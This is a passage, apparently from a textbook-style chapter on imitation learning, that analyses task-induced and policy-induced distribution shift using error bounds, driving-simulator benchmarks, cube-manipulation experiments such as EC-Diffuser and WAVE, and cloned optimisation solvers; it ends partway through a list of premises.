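Expert corrections aren't always worth the extra effort, even against policy-induced shift. Gawas and colleagues trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs as experts. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information, including about arrivals the policy couldn't foresee. With experts that lacked this information, a single batch of demonstrations already worked well.

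### How much error a new task can add

A short calculation limits the damage from task-induced shift, provided the demonstrations contain every kind of situation that the hard task will present.

Sort the situations into kinds, such as cluttered and uncluttered scenes. Let p(s) be the share of kind s in the easy demonstrations, and q(s) its share in the situations an expert would visit on the hard task. Let e(s) be the policy's error rate in situations of that kind. The error rate on the easy task is then ε = Σ p(s)e(s). Suppose no kind of situation is more than C times as common in the hard task as in the demonstrations, so that q(s) ≤ C·p(s) for every s. If the correct actions are unchanged, then

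$$\text{error rate on the hard task}\ =\ \sum_s q(s)\,e(s)\ \le\ \sum_s C\,p(s)\,e(s)\ =\ C\varepsilon$$

The calculation uses the same e(s) for both tasks, which requires that the correct actions stay the same and that scenes within a kind be alike. If "cluttered" scenes have two cubes in the demonstrations but ten in the hard task, they belong in separate kinds, and the share of ten-cube scenes in the demonstrations is zero.

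Suppose cluttered scenes make up 1% of the demonstrations and 40% of the hard task. Then C = 0.40/0.01 = 40, and an error rate of ε = 0.001 can become 0.04. For example, suppose the policy makes five mistakes on 5,000 held-out pairs of situation and action, 50 of which come from cluttered scenes. If all five mistakes are among those 50, the policy fails in 10% of cluttered scenes, and its error rate on the hard task is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the mistakes are spread evenly over all scenes, the error rate on the hard task stays at 0.001.

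The average error rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies. Counting the mistakes made in clutter separately would help, but 50 pairs could all come from a single run of 50 steps, which is very little evidence.

The larger error rate raises the T²ε bound on the number of steps lost to compounding error. For a task of T = 20 steps, the bound rises from 0.4 to 400 × 0.04 = 16. It also reaches the full length of the task, and so becomes useless, at 25 steps instead of 1,000.

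Corrections on the easy task reduce only part of this. If the policy recovers from each mistake within five steps, and the shares of cluttered scenes also hold for the situations the policy reaches, the bound falls from 16 to 5 × 20 × 0.04 = 4, which still includes the factor of 40.

If the demonstrations contain no clutter, no value of C satisfies the condition, because ε is the same whether the policy is wrong in every cluttered scene or in none. In the worst case, the hard-task error rate is at least 0.4 however small ε is, so the bound is at least 160 for a 20-step task.

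Transfer to situations the demonstrations don't cover therefore requires an assumption about structure. One such assumption is that the arm can handle a cube the same way regardless of what else is on the table. A network that processes each cube separately has this assumption built in. It is reasonable when the cubes are far apart but false when one blocks another, and it can't be tested with demonstrations that contain only one cube.

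### Three regimes of difficulty

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, used the same step to study policy-induced shift. Their C compares the situations the learned policy visits with those the expert visited on the same task. They divide imitation problems into three regimes:

| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's policy? | Did the expert visit every situation the policy reaches? | Remedy |
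|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More demonstrations, a large enough network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who corrects the policy |

In the easy regime, enough data drives ε to zero, so no errors remain to compound. This analysis assumes unlimited data, so small errors could still cause problems in continuous control. But when Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control problems with 25 demonstrations each, the clones nearly always scored within the expert's margin of error. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding error that engineers encounter in practice.

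In the Goldilocks regime, the network can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every state the policy reaches. Plain behaviour cloning then loses at most CμTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller, where μ is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause.

Spencer and colleagues propose a method called ALICE to remove the factor C. In its simplest version, a computer runs the policy in a simulator, estimates how much more often the policy visits each demonstrated situation than the expert did, and weights the demonstrations in the loss accordingly. The policy trained with these weights will visit somewhat different situations, so the procedure repeats. With accurate weights, the loss is at most μTε, as with DAgger, without more work from the expert. This result is theoretical, since behaviour cloning left almost no room for improvement on the seven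 control problems.

In the hard regime, the policy reaches states the expert never visited, and reweighting the demonstrations cannot supply the missing examples. Spencer and colleagues see no alternative to an expert who interacts with the learner.

The same reasoning applies to a new task, except that the remedy depends on whether the demonstrations include any clutter. If 1% of them do, an engineer who knows how common clutter is in the hard task can give those examples 40 times their usual weight. This gives training the right mix, though the policy still has only a few cluttered examples to learn from. If the demonstrations include no clutter, the engineer has to collect new ones or rely on an assumption about structure.

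In the easy regime, a policy that makes no mistakes on a single task never leaves the expert's path, so gaps in coverage don't matter. But the hard task puts the policy into unfamiliar situations whether or not it makes mistakes, as with the blocked path in variant C.

### Cloned drivers in empty and dense traffic

Driving is a good test of these distinctions because a simulator can add traffic to a route without changing anything else. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) did this with NoCrash, a benchmark built on the open-source simulator CARLA. A program with access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians provided the demonstrations. The cloned driver had only a camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". It drove 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, and an attempt failed if the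 car had a significant collision or ran out of time.

| | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New town, new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

These are success rates for the best cloned driver, which learned from ten hours of demonstrations. The results are dated, but the pattern is still informative. The routes were the same at all three traffic levels, so a driver that only wandered off the road would have failed in the empty town too. In dense traffic in the training town, about 43% of attempts ended in a collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle.

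Codevilla and colleagues had also guarded against shift caused by the policy by disturbing the expert's steering during the demonstrations, so most of the drop seems to come from the new task. Some of it may still come from the policy's own mistakes, because disturbing the steering doesn't teach the policy to recover from braking late.

The training town had 30 to 70 vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians, so coverage of traffic wasn't zero. But when Codevilla and colleagues increased the training data from 10 to 100 hours of the same sort of recordings, success in dense traffic in the new town and weather fell from 25% to 13%. Adding hours with the same mix of situations doesn't change C.

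But the inequality doesn't explain why success fell. One cause was that drivers trained on more data more often stopped and never started again. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion (the policy had learned to rely on a misleading cue), while Spencer and colleagues treat such behaviour as policy-induced shift, in which one needless stop leads to the next. Chance also plays a part, since success rates in traffic could differ by up to 42% between training runs with different random seeds.

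### Newer drivers in rare situations

Newer driving models have better sensors and larger networks, and several use pretrained language models. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven of them in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something absent from the standard scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The routes average 219 metres, so drift has little time to build up, and any drift affects both routes in a pair. The difference in performance between the two is therefore a fairly clean measure of task-induced shift.

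On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. For SimLingo, a driver based on a vision-language model, it fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. For a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data, it fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were still solvable.

For the four strongest learned drivers, Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down a combined score of success and driving quality by what had changed:

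| Change to the route | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Something irrelevant, such as a cone in the next lane | Small |
| An unfamiliar reason to brake | 7.2% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | 33.6% |
| A need for behaviour that is rare in standard CARLA data, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

The drivers did fairly well when braking, a familiar response, was still right, and worst when they needed a response they had hardly ever seen. Some had learned rules that worked in the standard scenarios for the wrong reason. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects, scored a perfect 100 at steering around construction sites, but its score dropped to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The rules "go around cones" and "go around whatever blocks the lane" evidently fit the training data equally well.

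All four drivers also scored zero when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls showed a photograph of a road. For SimLingo, which has a single front camera, this comes close to concept shift, because the correct response to nearly the same image is now to brake. TransFuser++ has a laser scanner that measures distances, so its input did change, but it also drove on.

Road works raise a similar problem for planners trained on normal traffic. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested several of these planners in work zones reconstructed from dashcam videos. One of them, Pluto, takes lane centre lines as input. This probably helps on ordinary roads, but it hurts performance where the correct path leaves the lane.

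Other experiments show that policy-induced shift is still a problem. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares a network trained on recordings alone with one trained in closed loop, where its own actions affect what it observes next. Neither network had trained on the busy German intersections used for the test. At one of them, the published differences imply that the first network collided in about 1.3% of six-second runs when it planned once and about 10% when it replanned every half second. The second network's collision rate rose from about 1.4% to 4.6%.

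The intersection was equally unfamiliar at every planning rate, but the planning rate changed how often the network had to act on the results of its own earlier decisions. Policy-induced shift therefore probably explains the increase. This explanation also fits the finding that robot arms often do better when they carry out several actions between observations.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two shifts separately. The planners learned from traffic in the United States and Singapore. One test puts them in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, many crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. The other adds random errors to the acceleration and steering commands to push the car off course.

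The imitation-trained planners' scores dropped by up to 76% in the new cities, even though Canevaro and colleagues had loosened several scoring limits there. These planners also kept drifting when the command errors lasted for several steps in a row. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, whose training included the results of its own mistakes, lost at most 8% under the strongest disturbances. This is what one would expect if policy-induced shift is the cause on this track, but the evidence comes from a single planner, which differs from the others in more than its training.

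The drop in the new cities is harder to attribute. The crowds and street layouts are covariate shift, but local driving customs also differ, and they may change the correct action in a scene that looks familiar.

Long routes combine the two shifts. *Longest6 v2*, a CARLA benchmark, has long drives with many complex scenarios, and *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier drivers trained by large-scale imitation completed none successfully. We can infer little about the cause from a whole-task success rate of 0%. Even without drift, a driver that gets through 80% of single scenarios, roughly SimLingo's rate on familiar routes, would get through 20 independent ones in a row about 1% of the time.

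Longer drives may be much less of a problem when there is no traffic. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small driving policy, trained by behavior cloning on 3.3 hours of demonstrations, that drove on empty roads for hours without a collision, making 72,000 decisions an hour. This is weak evidence because Kieto didn't log the runs as a benchmark and the policy received route points calculated from the car's exact position.

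## When the harder task has more objects

Adding cubes to a table, as in variant B of the cube example, is one of the cleaner ways to study a shift that comes from the task, because the robot, the table and the type of cube stay the same. Researchers have trained policies on three cubes and run them on six, and one group trained on seven and ran on thirty.

### Why an ordinary network fails

Suppose a policy's input is three coordinates for the gripper, three for each cube's position and three for each cube's goal. One cube gives 9 numbers, three cubes give 21 and six give 39. The first layer of an ordinary network has separate weights for each input number, so a network built for three cubes has no weights for the 18 numbers that three more cubes add.

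If an engineer reserves input slots for six cubes but trains the network only on three-cube demonstrations, the unused slots are filled with zeros. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights for slots four to six, whose inputs are always zero, stay essentially at their random starting values. When a fourth cube appears, the network multiplies its position by these untrained weights.

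Even the trained slots waste data. Each slot has its own weights, so the network has to learn to push a cube separately for each slot. The same scene can also produce many different inputs, because three cubes can fill three slots in 6 ways and six cubes can fill six slots in 720.

Camera images avoid the slot problem, since six cubes fit into the same picture as one. But a typical image encoder compresses the whole picture into a single list of numbers, and an extra cube can change all of them at once. Qi and colleagues cloned policies with encoders of this kind, training and testing them on the same number of cubes. With 2,000 demonstrations for each number of cubes, the better policy, VQ-BeT, delivered a single cube in 93% of attempts, but it delivered both cubes in only 5% of attempts when there were two, and all three in less than 1% when there were three. Such a policy fails with several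 cubes even when it doesn't have to transfer from fewer, probably because the number of arrangements grows much faster than the data.

### Treating the scene as a set

The usual remedy is to give the network a set of objects instead of a fixed list, and to process every object with the same weights. In the simplest version, from *Deep Sets* (Zaheer and colleagues, 2017), the policy has the form

$$\text{action}\ =\ g\Big(\text{gripper},\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i)\Big)$$

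Here x_i holds the position, colour and goal of cube i. The same small network φ turns each x_i into a list of numbers, and g turns the sum of these lists into an action. A fourth cube only adds another term to the sum. The order of the cubes makes no difference, and what the network learns from pushing the red cube applies to the blue one too.

A network that accepts any number of cubes may still perform badly with more cubes than it was trained on. With six cubes the sum is about twice as large as with three, so g receives values outside the range it was trained on. Averaging keeps the values in range, but one misplaced cube makes up a third of the average in a three-cube scene and only a thirtieth in a thirty-cube scene, which may be too little to change g's output much.

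Transformers use attention, which averages over the objects using weights that the network computes from them. Suppose the cube that matters gets a score 3 points higher than each of the others. With n cubes, its share of the weight is e³/(e³ + n − 1), which is 91% with three cubes, 80% with six and 41% with thirty. Veličković and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Is Not Enough* that this dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. Training on three-cube demonstrations does little to widen the gap in scores, because a 91% share is usually enough.

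The argument that a policy should nevertheless transfer from three cubes to six has three premises:

1. The correct way to move a cube is the same for every cube.
2. Other cubes matter only if they are close to the cube being moved or to its path, and it is no more crowded there than in the demonstrations.
3. Demonstrations with few cubes are enough to learn which cube to move next, including when one has to wait for another.

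If all of this is true, every situation in a six-cube task already occurs in three-cube demonstrations, and only the task's length is new. Shared weights build in the assumption that one rule fits every cube, but six cubes still crowd the table more than three, and the policy may still not learn a workable order.

### EC-Diffuser from three cubes to six

The system that Qi and colleagues built, EC-Diffuser, puts this argument to the test with behaviour cloning. It chooses an action in four steps:

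1. An encoder breaks each of two camera images into 24 "particles". Each particle is a list of ten numbers for position, size, approximate depth, transparency and local appearance. The encoder learned this without labels, by reconstructing images from their particles.
2. A transformer reads the particles of the current images and of images showing the goal. It processes them all with the same weights and gets no information about their order within an image.
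3. Starting from random numbers, the transformer removes noise step by step until it has a short sequence of actions, along with the particles it predicts for the next images. This procedure is called diffusion.
4. The robot carries out the first action only, and the process starts again with new images.

Diffusion helps because several actions can be correct at once. If half the demonstrations go left to the red cube first and half go right to the blue one, a policy that outputs a single best guess may steer between them and reach neither. A diffusion model samples an action, so it can go left or right.

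Qi and colleagues' expert was a reinforcement learning agent with access to exact positions. For the test with more objects, the cloned policy learned only from demonstrations with three cubes, whose colours varied among six options. But the encoder had trained on 600,000 images of six cubes. The test therefore shows that the policy can transfer to more cubes than it was trained on, but doesn't show whether the vision system can.

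The next table compares the measured results with Fⁿ, which would be the whole-task success rate if each of n cubes reached its goal independently with probability F.

| Cubes | Success fraction | Whole-task success if independent | Whole-task success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 96% | 96.8% |
| 3 (training) | 88.6% | 70% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 54% | 62.5% |
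| 5 | 76.7% | 27% | 44.8% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 13% | 24.0% |

The policy placed all six cubes correctly in 24% of attempts, almost twice the 13% (0.711⁶) expected if each cube succeeded or failed independently. Failures must therefore cluster, with some attempts misplacing several cubes and others none. The average attempt left 1.7 cubes out of place, and since 76% of attempts failed, the average failed attempt left about 2.3 out of place.

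Whole-task success fell from 83% with three cubes to 24% with six, partly because there were more cubes to deliver. If the policy had still delivered 88.6% of cubes, independently of each other, whole-task success with six would have been 48%. The rest of the drop, from 48% to 24%, means the policy also got worse at delivering each cube.

All the other cloned policies did much worse. The best of them also used diffusion and the same particles, but produced only actions, not predicted images. It delivered 90% of cubes when there was one, 39% with three and 12% with six. The other three policies stayed below 20% at every count, including three cubes, the number they had trained on.

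To find out which parts matter, Qi and colleagues changed the system one part at a time, now training and testing on the same number of cubes. These are the whole-task results for three:

| Version | Whole-task success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89% |
| Exact positions instead of particles | 92% |
| One camera instead of two | 69% |
| No predicted images | 53% |
| A different object encoder (slot attention) | 26% |
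| One list of numbers for the whole image | 1% |
| No diffusion | 0% |

The figure for the version without predicted images varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Slot attention did poorly even though it also describes a scene as a set of objects. Shared weights are of little use if the encoder can't tell the cubes apart, and Qi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the encoder sometimes merging neighbouring cubes into one.

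The same system does much worse when the rule it learned doesn't fit the new objects. After training on cubes, it succeeded in 89% of attempts with three star-shaped blocks and 84% with three rectangular blocks, but only 14% with three T-shaped blocks. The encoder represented each T as a cluster of cubes, which reasonably describes how it looks. But a T turns differently from a cube when pushed, and the policy had only learned how single cubes move.

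Qi and colleagues also trained a policy to rotate three T-shaped blocks to a target orientation, then tested it with four. The average error rose from about 47 to 54 degrees. Random behaviour gives an error of 90 degrees, so the policy wasn't very good even with three blocks, and the small increase isn't strong evidence of transfer.

### Stacking

*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) retested EC-Diffuser on harder tasks in which the arm also picks up cubes. The training data again had three cubes, but much of the recorded behaviour wasn't aimed at a particular goal.

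They compared the cloned policy with a system of two parts. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same recordings moves the arm. A diffusion network proposes intermediate arrangements, and the system picks the one closest to the final goal among those it estimates the arm can reach. These are whole-task success rates when both systems read exact positions:

| Task | EC-Diffuser | Reinforcement learning with intermediate goals |
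|---|---|---|
| Placing 1 cube | 85% | 97% |
| Placing 3 (training) | 45% | 83% |
| Placing 4 | 43% | 65% |
| Placing 6 | 9% | 26% |
| Stacking, 2 cubes | 88% | 70% |
| Stacking, 3 (training) | 44% | 44% |
| Stacking, 4 cubes | 1.5% | 29% |

The two systems stack three cubes equally well, but the cloned policy hardly ever succeeds with four. Systems that do equally well on the training task can therefore differ in how well they transfer to a harder one.

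One possible reason is that the intermediate goals reduce a task with many cubes to something like a one-cube task. In the placing task, the average proposal moved 1.4 of the three cubes, while a network trained to output a single best guess proposed moving almost all three at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because even without intermediate goals, the reinforcement learning policy fell only from 29% to 17% when the fourth cube was added to the stacking task, a much smaller drop than the cloned policy's.

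Haramati and colleagues also ran all the systems on camera images. EC-Diffuser stayed below 4% even with a single cube, so we can't use those results to measure the effect of adding cubes. They do show how much a cloned policy depends on clean demonstrations and a simple scene, both of which it had in the original experiments.

### A one-cube skill in a crowded scene

Training on three cubes already exposes a policy to collisions and choices about order. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, instead started from a policy that had handled only one cube. It had learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, so the experiment is evidence about reusing a one-cube policy, not about behavior cloning in particular.

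The robot is a simulated gantry, which moves a gripper along rails above the workspace. A fixed program picked the nearest cube whose goal was free and, in stacking, already had its support in place, then showed the policy a scene with only that cube. The program thus gave the policy a workable order and only familiar inputs. Even so, when building stacks of three, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs with one cube, but only 17% with two and none with three.

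The other cubes were still on the table, and the policy steered into them. It had also never learned to release a cube, because a one-cube run counted as a success as soon as the cube was at its goal, even if the gripper still held it. Every task with two or more cubes requires the policy to release a cube and back away without knocking it over.

Mattes and colleagues then tried to build a better policy in ten ways, counting the unchanged skill as one of them. Apart from the unchanged skill, every version trained on a mixture of one to seven cubes, with a reward for cubes in place and about 500 million simulated steps. The table shows whole-task success for stacks of three, with their own method, WAVE, in the first row:

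| Method | 1 cube | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAVE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 48% |
| WAVE with input changes fixed for the whole run | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| One-cube skill, unchanged | 97% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skill, fine-tuned | 88% | 42% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skill, fine-tuned with a view of nearby cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
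| The same, with a penalty for departing from the skill | 98% | 64% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skill hands over to a learner partway through each training run | 87% | 45% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skill, steered by learned intermediate goals | 83% | 53% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Object-based transformer that first imitates the skill | 94% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Object-based transformer from scratch | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
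| New policy from scratch with a view of nearby cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The transformer that first imitates the skill is the closest thing here to a cloned policy. It did better on an easier task, placing cubes in a line, where it scored 82% with one cube and 37% with three, but it again failed completely with six.

Nine of the ten methods failed on the numbers of cubes they had trained on, so, as Mattes and colleagues point out, the zeros don't show how they would have handled more cubes if they had learned the task. In the 2024 work by Haramati, Daniel and Tamar that introduced it, the object-based transformer did learn to push three cubes and then handled up to six.

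WAVE leaves the one-cube skill unchanged and adds two small networks around it. One selects the next cube. The other, the warping network, looks at the surroundings of that cube and edits the numbers going into and out of the skill. It replaces a number z by

$$z' = m\,z + o$$

and chooses a new multiplier m and offset o for each number at every step. With m = 1 and o = 0, the skill acts as it always did, and training starts close to this setting.

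The warping network can steer the gripper around a stack by shifting the goal given to the skill to one side, then shifting it back once the gripper has passed. It can release a cube by setting the multiplier of the gripper command to 0 and supplying its own command through the offset. Mattes and colleagues tested this by switching off the output edits mid-run. The resulting delay was largest while the robot was releasing a cube and moving away from it.

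The warping network's input doesn't grow with the number of cubes. The network scores each of the other cubes separately and keeps only the lowest value of each score across those cubes, so a neighbour 5 cm away has the same effect in a scene of three cubes as in a scene of thirty. Averaging or attention would dilute that effect as cubes were added.

After training on at most seven cubes, WAVE completed at least 92% of runs with up to twenty cubes in stacks of three. With thirty cubes, the completion rate ranged from 90% for a line to 8% for a pyramid.

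WAVE's success depended on the order in which it moved the cubes. When Mattes and colleagues replaced the learned selection with a random choice among cubes whose goals were free and supported, WAVE completed no run with five or more cubes in stacking or the pyramid. Always choosing the nearest of these cubes worked about as well as the learned selection in stacking, and better when arranging cubes in a square. In the pyramid, where many cubes have to wait for others, the learned selection was clearly better, averaging 47% success beyond the training range, compared with 19% for choosing the nearest cube.

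These results have limits. The policies read exact positions, and a run counts as complete even if the last cube is still in the gripper. A simulated robot arm, which is bulkier than the gantry, succeeded in only 75% of runs when stacking six cubes, even though it had trained with six. A physical arm was tested in ten runs with five cubes, two of them already in place. All five cubes reached their goals in eight runs, but the robot also released the last cube and left both towers standing in only five runs.

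### Net progress

Mattes and colleagues also investigated why WAVE fails when there are many cubes. They defined an attempt as the time the robot spends on one selected cube. They then measured p, the share of attempts that put the cube in place, and λ, the average number of finished cubes that an attempt knocks out of place. The net progress per attempt is ρ = p − λ.

| Cubes | p | λ | Net progress ρ | Attempts needed per cube, 1/ρ |
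|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 9 |

The robot is almost as good at placing a cube among thirty as among three, but with thirty it destroys nearly as much as it builds. If each attempt adds a net ρ cubes on average, finishing N cubes takes about N/ρ attempts. The time limit allowed roughly eight attempts per cube, which wasn't quite enough for thirty cubes. Tripling the limit raised success at thirty cubes from 48% to 67%.

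More time can't help if net progress reaches zero before the task is done. Suppose 76% of attempts place their cube, and each attempt has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of knocking over each finished cube. With 10 finished cubes, an attempt gains 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46 cubes on average. With 25, it gains almost nothing, so the number of finished cubes hovers around 25 and reaches 30 only by luck. In the pyramid, measured net progress was slightly negative at 20 cubes, and whole-task success was 19%.

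EC-Diffuser had 89% of cubes in place at the end of a three-cube run and 71% at the end of a six-cube run. Its policy may have become worse at pushing, or it may have pushed just as well and then disturbed cubes already in place. The published figures aren't enough to tell which happened. The difference matters because more practice at pushing would do little for a policy that mainly needs to avoid the cubes it has already placed.

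It also weakens the premise that other cubes matter only locally. At any moment, only the cubes near the gripper are at risk. But a task with more cubes takes longer, and more finished work can be undone, so a small local risk can decide whether the whole task succeeds.

### Cloned solvers

Cloned policies transfer further when their actions can't knock anything over. According to Mattes and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy that only decides which object goes where, while a fixed program carries out each movement. The policy filled 75% of goals, averaged over tests with up to 40 objects. Optimisation software involves no physical movement at all, because its objects are variables or cities.

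An integer program is a problem whose answer must consist of whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send to each depot. A solver first ignores this requirement. If the answer includes 2.6 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and repeats this until it has proved which whole-number answer is best. At each split, it must choose a variable to branch on. A rule called strong branching tries the candidates before choosing, which keeps the search small but makes every choice slow.

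Gasse, Chételat and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, cloned strong branching. Their network represents a problem as a graph that links each variable to the constraints it appears in. It uses shared weights, so it accepts problems of any size. It learned on small problems and then ran on larger ones. These are average solving times for one family, set covering, where the task is to cover a list of requirements as cheaply as possible:

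| Requirements | Cloned rule | Default rule of the SCIP solver | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (training) | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 27% |
| 1,000 | 42 s | 60 s | 29% |
| 2,000 | 1,490 s | 1,677 s | 11% |

The cloned rule was still ahead on problems four times as large as those it had learned from, but by a smaller margin. In another family of problems, where the goal is to find the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them, it solved fewer of the largest problems within the time limit than the default rule did. Mistakes also do unusually little harm here, because a bad choice makes the search longer but the solver still proves that its final answer is correct.

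The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. *BQ-NCO* (Drakulic, Michel and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that was trained to imitate optimal tours of 100 cities and then planned tours of 1,000. The policy chose one city at a time, without search, and its tours were about 0.4% longer than optimal with 100 cities and about 2.3% longer with 1,000.

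The design relies on the fact that cities the salesperson has already visited no longer affect the rest of the route. The salesperson still has to go from the current city through all the unvisited ones and back to the start, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. Drakulic and colleagues therefore remove the visited cities from the input and run the whole network again at every step. This means a 100-city demonstration contains examples of nearly every smaller size, and the last 100 steps of a 1,000-city tour involve numbers of cities that the network was trained on.

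Not every network with shared weights does this well. POMO, an earlier policy trained by reinforcement learning on 100 cities, produces tours about 40% longer than optimal with 1,000. It processes the whole map once at the start and reuses the result at every step, so all its choices depend on a description of an unfamiliar map. POMO and BQ-NCO also differ in their training, but a later cloned policy with a design closer to BQ-NCO's (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also stayed within about 3% of optimal at 1,000 cities. This suggests that it is important to describe the remaining problem again at every step.

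Larger maps in these tests are also denser. With ten times as many cities in the same square, each city is about √10, or 3.2, times closer to its neighbours. *INViT* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by giving the network only the cities nearest to the current one and enlarging that part of the map to a standard size. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning on 100 cities, then gets much the same kind of input on a map with 10,000.

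### When local structure stays the same

In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) explain when to expect results like these from networks that work on graphs. One could turn the cube task into a graph by linking any two cubes less than 20 cm apart. Each layer of the network updates a cube's numbers using its own numbers and those of the cubes linked to it. After d layers, the output for a cube depends only on the cubes within d links of it and how they are connected. Yehudai and colleagues call this information the cube's d-pattern.

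Two cubes with the same d-pattern get the same output, however many other cubes are in the scene. If the patterns in the large scenes are also common in the small ones, and the correct output depends only on the pattern, then low error on small scenes implies low error on large ones. The Cε inequality applies again here, with patterns as the kinds of situation.

If the large scenes contain new patterns, low error on small scenes does not guarantee low error on large ones. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, in this case, a network can fit the small graphs perfectly and fail on the large ones, even when the same network with different weights would solve both. In their experiments, training often produced a network that failed on the large graphs.

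Whether the patterns change depends on how the task grows. If three cubes are scattered at random over a table of one square metre, each has on average about 0.25 neighbours within 20 cm, ignoring the edges. With thirty cubes on the same table, the average rises to about 3.6. If the table is also ten times as large, the average is about 0.36, close to that in the training scenes. Thirty cubes on the larger table may therefore be an easier transfer than six on the original one, and the number of cubes alone is a poor measure of how much harder the task has become.

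The theory fits several of WAVE's results. In a line, a cube has at most two direct neighbours however long the line is, and Mattes and colleagues widened the workspace to fit thirty cubes. Success there was 90%. As a filled square grows, more goals have neighbours on all sides, and success with thirty cubes was 55%. A pyramid also gains layers as it grows, and success was 8%. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the ranking suggests that the theory is right but doesn't prove it.

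In another test, the towers were six cubes tall. The training scenes had at most seven cubes, so the robot had built a first tower but had never stacked anything on the base of a second. It still completed at least 97% of runs with up to eleven cubes, enough for a second tower of five. Up close, the second tower looked like the first, so only the scene as a whole was new.

The theory gives less reason to expect transfer in networks where every object attends to every other, as in EC-Diffuser's transformer. Every cube is then a neighbour of every other cube, so each added cube changes all the patterns. Such a network can still learn to ignore distant cubes, but it can fit three-cube demonstrations without doing so.

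Checking whether the patterns change requires scenes from the hard task but no demonstrations, because the check doesn't use the correct actions. Yehudai and colleagues also use such unlabelled examples to improve transfer. In addition to the main task, they train the network to describe the local patterns in large graphs.

In a simple check of this kind, Mattes and colleagues found that the selected cube's nearest neighbour was closer than any in training in at most 0.14% of attempts. By that measure, the thirty-cube scenes were familiar, but the robot knocked over twice as many finished cubes per attempt as it did with seven cubes. The distance to one neighbour may be too crude a description, since it leaves out how many finished cubes surround the selected one or lie along the robot's route. To predict transfer this way, an engineer therefore has to describe the surroundings in enough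 detail to include whatever the robot might hit.

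## When the harder task has a different optimal policy

In variant C of the cube example, where a second cube blocks the way, the easy demonstrations fit two rules equally well: "go straight to the spot", and "take the shortest free path, and clear one if there is none". Bayes' rule shows why more of the same demonstrations can't tell them apart. If D stands for the demonstrations, then

$$\frac{P(\text{free path}\mid D)}{P(\text{straight}\mid D)}\ =\ \frac{P(\text{free path})}{P(\text{straight})}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{free path})}{P(D\mid \text{straight})}$$

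The last factor compares how well the two rules predict the recorded actions. On an empty table the shortest free path is the straight line, so this factor is always 1, and someone who starts out thinking the rules equally likely should still think so after a million such demonstrations. Now suppose that in one demonstration the path is blocked and the expert spends ten steps clearing it. If each rule allows a 1% chance of a slip at every step, the last factor is (0.99/0.01)¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, in favour of the free-path rule.

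A network can learn far more than two rules, including "go straight unless the table looks exactly as it did in that one run", so in practice it needs more than one demonstration with a blocked path. Still, a handful of these can be more useful than thousands of ordinary demonstrations. A dataset can easily lack them by chance. If 1% of runs have a blocked path, a set of 100 demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing none.

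### The argument for transfer

The argument that a policy will act correctly on the hard task anyway has three premises:

1. The policy fits the demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations show every consideration that matters on the hard task.
3. Of all the rules that fit the demonstrations, training selects the intended one.

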